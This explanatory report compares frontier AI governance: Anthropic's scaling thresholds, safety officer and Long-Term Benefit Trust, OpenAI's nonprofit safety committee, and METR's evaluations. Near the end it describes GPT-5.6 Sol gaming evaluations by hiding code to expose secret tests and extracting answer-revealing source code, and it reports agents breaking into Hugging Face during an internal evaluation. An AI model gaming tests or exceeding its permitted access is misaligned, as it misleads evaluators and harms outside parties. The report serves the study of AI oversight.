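In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. CB-1 and CBRN-3 use nearly the same test, which is whether a model helps people with basic training. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that cross CB-1. It has had those protections since Opus 4, so the finding required few new measures.

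CB-2 is harder to judge. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The team would also need to be able to take a new weapon from design through testing and formulation to dissemination, with potential consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

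Nobody can safely test that whole process, so someone has to decide whether a model that answers well on parts of it could replace the specialist.

A model could also make an attack much more likely without crossing the threshold. Suppose a team without a specialist has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages, and so about a 6% chance of completing them all. If a model raises the chance to 90% at three stages but doesn't help with the fourth, the team's overall chance of success rises roughly sixfold, to about 36%. The model still hasn't replaced the specialist for the whole job, so it hasn't crossed the threshold.

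Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", shortly before it published its findings on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Focusing on scarce expertise makes sense if a lack of it stops most attackers. But a model could also cross the 2025 version, CBRN-4, by substantially speeding up an existing weapons programme. A model that speeds up experts' work without replacing them might therefore have crossed the 2025 threshold but not the 2026 one, although the 2025 threshold concerned state programmes.

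The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share warnings with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, enough to resist well-funded attackers, but it doesn't promise to provide that alone. Without that promise, Anthropic has less temptation to find that a model is below CB-2, but an honest finding of danger would lead to less protection than Anthropic itself considers appropriate.

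### The AI research threshold

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic would have had to make a similar argument about misaligned goals if the model had crossed the threshold, so the finding made less practical difference.

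The threshold in version 3.4 is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly improvement. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure of effective scale, they would become 81 times better at the doubled pace.

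Someone still has to estimate what progress would have been without AI. Suppose human researchers alone would now manage only a threefold yearly improvement, because the easy advances are gone, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since a threefold improvement takes six months instead of a year, but the overall trend is unchanged. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not count, because steady progress is not a sign of runaway acceleration. That follows from the threshold's purpose, but the company's research could by then already depend heavily on AI.

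This definition also determines when Anthropic must seek outside review of a Risk Report, because review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits information needed to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times. The chief executive and the officer propose the wording of the threshold, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether a model has met the threshold.

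### How independent is the officer?

The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses this person, how long they serve, or how Anthropic sets their pay. It also doesn't prevent them from owning shares or holding another senior job.

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, took on the role of safety officer after the policy's first year, according to AI Productivity. He was therefore presumably one of the two people who approved the release of Opus 4, while also serving as Anthropic's chief scientist. A co-founder would normally also have a large financial stake in the company.

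Anthropic is far stricter about external reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, a standard that no co-founder with shares could meet.

The case for choosing someone senior is that a co-founder understands the technology, can get answers from staff, and is harder to ignore or dismiss than a newly hired compliance officer. But an officer who thinks like the chief executive adds little as a second signatory. An officer who disagrees faces immediate personal consequences for refusing, while the harm from a wrong approval may never become visible.

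A route to the board would help, but the policy provides one mainly for complaints about violations. If staff report the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, and the board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. The policy doesn't say the officer can go to the board with a disagreement about a release. Anthropic could fix much of this without hiring an outsider if the board appointed the officer, had to approve any dismissal, and heard directly from the officer whenever the two decision-makers disagreed.

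Another weakness is that the same officer polices the rules, interprets them and proposes new ones, and so can deal with a violation by relaxing the rule. In a review of its first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed this voluntarily and began tracking the missing techniques. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That may have been a sensible way to avoid rushed work, but it also loosened the deadline Anthropic had missed.

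### How other developers compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, gives a rough comparison of twelve frameworks. It grades each on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for risk governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

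Anthropic scored highest on governance with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. The median was 20%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most developers could score much higher by adopting each other's commitments.

| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
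| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Ability to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| **Governance overall** | **49%** | **35%** | **12%** |

Anthropic's lead comes partly from having a safety officer at all. The graders could not tell whether the officer belonged to what risk managers call the first line, which makes decisions, or the second line, which advises and challenges the decision-makers. OpenAI scored 90% for its standing advisory group, while Anthropic scored 10% because it seeks comments but has no permanent committee to provide them.

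These scores measure what companies have written down, not how well they make decisions. Anthropic's 75% for external audit, for example, reflects a roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures, and that review does not assess whether its judgments were right. The study graded version 2.2, so the scores don't reflect the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came second, but it disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

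Google DeepMind scored low mostly because it discloses so little. Its framework covered more kinds of risk than any other in the study and gave the clearest reasons for linking security levels to threats. But it did not identify the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" it said would conduct reviews. Google DeepMind may have a demanding internal process, but readers of its framework could not tell who sits on those bodies or whether any of them could refuse a release over management's objections.

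## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a nonprofit committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's leadership decides on releases, but the Safety and Security Committee can block one over management's objections. This small committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members have a legal duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

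### From advice to a veto

The committee was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors led it, with Bret Taylor as chair. One of them was chief executive Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security.

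After that review, Altman stepped down from the committee, which became an independent oversight body with no employees as members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on the safety tests for major releases and report on problems afterwards. The committee could delay a release "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the four could act alone. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the same power without mentioning the full board.

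The committee might have lost this role under OpenAI's original plan to reorganise, which was meant to make raising money easier but would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing the plans. In September 2025 they warned the board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). In October they let a revised plan go ahead, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

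| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Altman a member? | Yes | No | No |
| Employees on the committee | Five | None | None |
| Power over a release | Recommend to the board | Delay, with the full board | Require safety measures, up to a halt |

### What the committee can do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release, so it doesn't have to show that a model has crossed one and can act on dangers they don't cover. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's conditions.

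The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could cover training and internal testing as well as releases, but neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. A power limited to releases would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were taking part in an internal evaluation.

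Kolter has described the committee's power more modestly than the memorandum, which uses the word "require". He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can "request" delays until the company takes certain precautions, and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. The difference in wording would matter only if management refused a delay. The committee could then point to the memorandum, and the California attorney general could take a dispute over its terms to court in San Francisco.

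### Who the members answer to

The memorandum requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings and must receive everything the company's directors get on safety. The memorandum doesn't specify who appoints the other members. Boards normally choose their own committees, so presumably the nonprofit's directors appoint them.

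The committee members' legal duty is much clearer than that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Nonprofit directors owe loyalty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. On safety and security, even the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

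But by early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The committee's other three members have to ignore shareholders' interests when they discuss safety and then weigh them in other company business. D'Angelo also runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer. The full nonprofit board could presumably narrow the committee's authority too, since the memorandum requires it only to notify the California attorney general in advance.

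The attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining that board and the committee, and he appears to meet the requirement. If the committee's other four members have stayed, three of its five members still sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's.

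The foundation's rights as an owner back up the committee. A special class of shares gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs its approval to change the mission or sell major assets. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation's 26% stake carries 26% of the votes and it opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to support it. That would be hard to organise but not impossible. Shareholders couldn't remove Kolter this way, because he isn't on the company's board.

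The foundation also has a financial interest in fast releases. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued its stake at around $130 billion. If a delay took 1% off the company's value, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to invest in good causes in 2026. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards speed. Committee members aren't supposed to consider shareholders' financial interests, but this rule may not fully remove the bias, because a director could sincerely believe that money for medical research serves the mission.

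### What is known about its use

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had "formally requested" a delay twice, and its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

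This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But details of when and why it asked for the delays are missing, and two delays of a few days would be much weaker evidence than two of several months. There is no documented case of the committee permanently stopping a release that management wanted.

The committee's role in the Astra decisions is also unclear. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, so it presumably approved its release. Company officials announced the Critical finding to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. No committee vote or written opinion on Astra appears to be public.

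The same goes for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Management may have withdrawn the model before the committee had anything to decide, or because it expected the committee to object. The committee may also have privately asked for the decision. The public announcement would be much the same in each case.

If management screens models well, an absence of halts is weak evidence of whether the committee is vigilant or passive. Suppose the committee reviews 20 releases, and a vigilant committee would halt one in ten of the models that staff first propose. If management sent all of them through unscreened, a vigilant committee would have only a 12% chance of halting none. If management first removed most of the bad ones, so that only one in a hundred models reaching the committee needed halting, that chance would rise to 82%, compared with 100% for a passive committee.

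Confidentiality makes the record even harder to interpret, because outsiders might mistake an actual halt for an ordinary schedule change. Some secrecy is defensible, since executives may give way more easily if doing so doesn't embarrass them, and safety reports can contain information useful to attackers. But OpenAI could still publish, some months later, how many delays the committee had requested and how long they lasted.

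OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. If the committee's approval right is as broad as the memorandum suggests, it could cover decisions like these. But someone has to recognise that a decision is important enough to bring to the committee, and the staff involved apparently didn't see how serious the problem was.

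### Staff and technical advice

The members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams, and in 2024 it retained outside advisers, including two former cybersecurity officials. But the committee probably gets most of its information from people who report to the management it oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support the committee.

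The foundation announced several senior hires in March 2026, but mainly for grantmaking and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Still, the description was odd, because the nonprofit can overrule the company on safety.

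The nonprofit could fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would also benefit from a few technical staff of its own.

Christiano's appointment should help. At OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He is also unlikely to assume that things are going well. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that there was a meaningful near-term risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. With Kolter, the committee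 now has at least two members who can question technical evidence in detail, but neither can personally check every training run.

### The test of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has made one high-stakes decision against management, and it was reversed within a week. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, the nonprofit had even more control over the business than it has now, and its legal authority to dismiss him was not seriously in doubt.

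Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor and main commercial partner, offered to hire them. Other investors considered suing the board. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chair.

The former directors later explained at the Musk trial why they had dismissed Altman. Tasha McCauley testified that he had repeatedly misled the board and that the board had not known of the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness for Musk said a board could not accept such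 conduct, if proven. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the trial didn't settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Even if the directors were right about everything, they would still have lost, because the staff they needed could leave and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Even some employees who worried about safety wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she had thought his return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees. The decision to remove Altman might have held better if the board had publicly given specific reasons and prepared staff and investors in advance, but it's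 hard to know whether that would have been enough.

### Why a halt might hold

Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees keep their jobs and their leader, and investors keep a company that can still sell its existing products. The committee can give management a list of problems to fix, so there is a clear way to end the dispute. Staff who disagree can resign, but they can't take the model's weights, so a walkout wouldn't by itself get the model released. Kolter's testimony fits this view, since the committee obtained two formal delays without the kind of revolt that followed Altman's dismissal.

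The 2025 agreements also strengthen the committee's position. The directors in 2023 had to defend a broad judgment about Sam Altman's honesty, whereas the committee has written authority to halt a release. If the company ignores a halt, an attorney general can go to court.

These advantages are probably enough to sustain a delay of a few weeks, but an indefinite halt to OpenAI's main product would be harder to sustain. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A long halt around that time could cost investors and employees a lot of money, which would give them some of the same reasons to resist as in 2023. If management kept resubmitting the model with small changes, the committee would have to keep refusing. The nonprofit's last resort would be to replace the company's directors, nearly all of whom are also directors of the nonprofit.

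A commercial partner might also be able to release a model that the committee had halted. Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal safety board evaluated it. The California memorandum gives the committee oversight of the nonprofit and the businesses it controls, and Microsoft isn't one of them. Whether a halt would bind Microsoft therefore depends on its contracts with OpenAI, and the memorandum doesn't require those contracts to give the committee a veto.

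## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: power over the board, not over releases

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to elect most of its board, which oversees the executives who decide whether to release a model. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust can't order a halt to a release.

### How the trust works

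Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the design, and in 2023 the company announced a purpose trust instead. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

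Anthropic reasoned that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, even though the public bears much of the risk from AI. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but they have no personal reason under that legal form to do so. The trust is meant to give them one, because a director who neglects the mission could lose their seat.

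Anthropic created a special share, called Class T, which the trustees vote as a unit. It pays them nothing and they can't sell it. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the share at first let them elect one of five directors, and that number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) dates the second seat to July 2024 and the end of that stage to November 2024, though the site's own check could not verify these dates.

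Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management can't simply replace one who causes trouble. The only original trustee still serving is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. Another original trustee, Paul Christiano, is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

By July 2026, Shah's fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs; and Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve (NDTV Profit, *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*). Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

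### Three safe seats and a disputed one

The board had grown to seven seats by the time Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of press reports, the trust elects three directors directly. Other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust takes part in nominating the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trust is usually said to control a majority of the board, but that count includes the seventh seat. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

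The trust can therefore count on choosing three of seven directors, one short of a majority. If the founders and the trust disagreed about a model, the seventh director would have the deciding vote, and neither side alone could replace that director.

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, according to a discussion of the critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names three more outside directors as of October 2026: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. If Kreps is still on the board, these four would match the number of seats in which the trust has a say, which suggests but does not confirm that they hold those seats.

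Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. It resembles OpenAI's committee in name, but it has no publicly known power to halt a release.

### What the trust can do about a model

The trust has several rights besides electing directors. Anthropic must notify it of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The board must consult it before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, including its capability thresholds, but can reject its advice. The trust also gets regular safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports.

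These rights don't let the trust decide that a model has crossed a threshold or that its safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make those decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive either, although a board majority could.

The trust's right to reject a Risk Report that relies on the risks rivals create is the closest it has to a veto. But these reports mainly cover models already on sale, so the trustees might reject one well after the release that worried them. Anthropic could also try to rewrite the report so that it no longer relied on rivals' risks.

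The trust's job is to make sure Anthropic's leaders have reason to test carefully for catastrophic risks and to protect their models from theft, even if a rival gets to market first. Anthropic has never presented the trust as a release committee, and it doesn't expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

### From a worried trustee to a delayed release

Suppose a trustee believes Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. The times below are rough estimates, because the trust has no published procedure for urgent cases.

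| Step | Time for this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| A trustee learns of the problem | 1 day to 4 weeks | 1 day to 4 weeks |
| Most of the trustees agree to act | 2 days to 2 weeks | 3 days to 6 weeks |
| The trust asks management to wait | 1 day to 1 week | 4 days to 7 weeks |
| The trust asks the board to order a delay | 3 days to 2 weeks | 1 to 9 weeks |
| The trust replaces directors who refuse | 1 week to 6 months | 2 weeks to 8 months |
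| The new board orders the delay | 1 day to 2 weeks | 2 weeks to 8½ months |

The first step, learning about a release, may be the hardest to speed up. Anthropic has no stated duty to tell the trust before it releases a model, so a trustee might not find out until the next briefing unless an employee tells them sooner.

Management might well agree to wait at the third step. Executives would not want five respected outsiders to object in public, and a short delay would hurt the company less than a fight over the board. Most of the trust's successes, if it had any, would probably come this way.

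If management refuses, the trust needs four directors' votes. Replacing its own three directors could take months if it has to search for candidates, although trustees could keep a list ready. Even three loyal replacements would need the seventh director's vote.

OpenAI took 27 days to get from "cannot rule out" to releasing Astra. If Anthropic moved at a similar pace, the trustees would have time to persuade management and perhaps the existing board, but probably not to install a new board. An order after the release could still make Anthropic withdraw the model, but it couldn't undo an attack that had already happened.

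The directors must also weigh stockholders' interests, even if the trust elected them. After Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The board could probably still dismiss the chief executive if it had honestly balanced profit against public safety. But Israel's answer suggests that the trust may not be able to force a drastic change.

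### Who can overrule the trustees

The most serious criticism of the trust has been that stockholders could change it or take away its powers. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, the trustees can amend the arrangement by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent.

According to Longterm Wiki, one way to use the third route until November 2025 was with 75% of voting power, not counting the trust's share and non-voting preferred stock. The other way depended on majorities among the founders and preferred stockholders. Under the 75% rule alone, holders of just over a quarter of the eligible votes could have protected the trust, but the alternative makes it hard to say how much protection that gave in practice.

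*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms or shown that the trustees could act against stockholders' wishes. Another post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called the company's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

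Anthropic answers that the trust is an experiment and that few people get something like this right on the first try. If the trustees turned out to be incompetent or captured by an outside interest, someone would need a way to correct the mistake. Anthropic expected most changes to happen by agreement, and it set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power.

This is a good argument for having some way to amend the trust, but a weaker one for giving the power to stockholders. The trust matters most when safety is expensive, which is also when stockholders have most to gain from getting rid of it. A court, or a panel whose members held no shares, could have corrected a bad trust without that conflict of interest. Keeping the terms private made the problem worse, because outsiders couldn't judge how easily investors could use the power.

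The possibility of being overruled could also discourage the trustees from acting. Suppose they value delaying a release at 20 units of avoided harm and the trust's continued existence at 50. If forcing the delay has a 30% chance of ending the trust, the expected loss is 15 units, which is less than 20, so they should act. At 50% the expected loss is 25, so they might stay quiet and save their influence for a later dispute.

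### What going public changed

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing documents disclosed much more about the company's control structure, including its five classes of shares, which partly addressed the complaint about secrecy.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
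|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none |

Outside investors now look like a much smaller threat to the trust. Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A columnist in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders would have no voice in running the company, but this also protects the trust.

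But the founders gained a lot of power. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* that a majority vote among the seven directs their 50.1%. Four people can therefore decide most shareholder votes. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders include chief executive Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who has served as Responsible Scaling Officer, so people who approve releases have a say in whether to overrule the trust that is supposed to check them.

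The need for employees' support provides some protection. Their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who plan to keep their gains have less influence. Still, Anthropic's employees might side with a popular chief executive against the trustees, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman, especially if they distrusted the trustees' technical judgment.

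The trust's power over the board also benefits the founders. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The committee must consent before anyone can fill or vacate the seventh seat.

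In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor worried that founder control might in effect outweigh the trust's power after the listing, and argued that Anthropic should preserve the trust's full powers. The details of the seventh seat make that worry reasonable. The balance should shift towards the trust once most founders have left and their special share expires, but that does little about the models they release before then.

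A public share price adds pressure not to delay releases. Anthropic reached a market value of about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and at that value a delay that took 1% off the price would cost shareholders, including many employees, $20 billion. Anthropic did warn investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to claim later that it misled them. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the safety of new systems. This is a personal promise about management's conduct, and it gives the trustees no new power to enforce it.

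### Independent trustees who depend on management

The trustees have better incentives than any other decision-maker inside OpenAI or Anthropic. They own no part of Anthropic, gain nothing from a release, and depend on each other for reappointment. By contrast, most members of OpenAI's committee also sit on the company's board.

A much bigger problem is that the trustees learn about models mainly from briefings and reports that management prepares, and there is no public sign that they employ their own technical staff. They might not know which question to ask until after a release. Their right to request an outside review helps, but someone has to suspect a problem first, and the review takes time.

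The trustees' expertise is in health, security, law, economics and physics. Stubbs is used to judging difficult experimental evidence, but the trust has had no AI safety researcher of Christiano's standing since he left. thezvi describes it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. The trust can pick sensible directors without anyone who can audit a virology test, but it would need such a person to decide whether Claude has crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons.

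The trust's legitimacy is mixed. Its legal purpose is to benefit humanity, but the public has no say in choosing or removing the trustees. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* also said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Publishing the trust's advice on major releases, even months later, would at least let outsiders see how the trust interprets its purpose.

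The trust would be more useful in an emergency if Anthropic notified the trustees before every major release and let any three of them delay it once, for 30 days, while an outside evaluator examined the model. The trustees wouldn't need to determine whether the model had crossed a danger threshold or win a dispute over who sits on the board, and a mistaken delay would set the release back by a month.

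## METR and the embedded evaluators: outsiders who can look but not stop

In practice, nonprofit evaluators can only inform the decision about whether a model is dangerous. They seem like natural candidates to make it, since they usually own no part of the developer and earn nothing from a launch, but the developer chooses who comes in and what they see, and can release the model whatever they conclude. METR examined OpenAI's models closely twice in summer 2026 and was unusually frank about the limits of both examinations.

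### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR then estimates the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

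In June, METR (2026) applied this test to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it exposed the secret tests by hiding code in its interim submissions. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

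The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the cheating attempts are discarded. The time horizon is probably shorter than this task in the first case and longer in the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

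Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. For a danger threshold, it could make a model look safer than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success could overstate the model's ability, since stealing an answer doesn't prove the model could have worked it out. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

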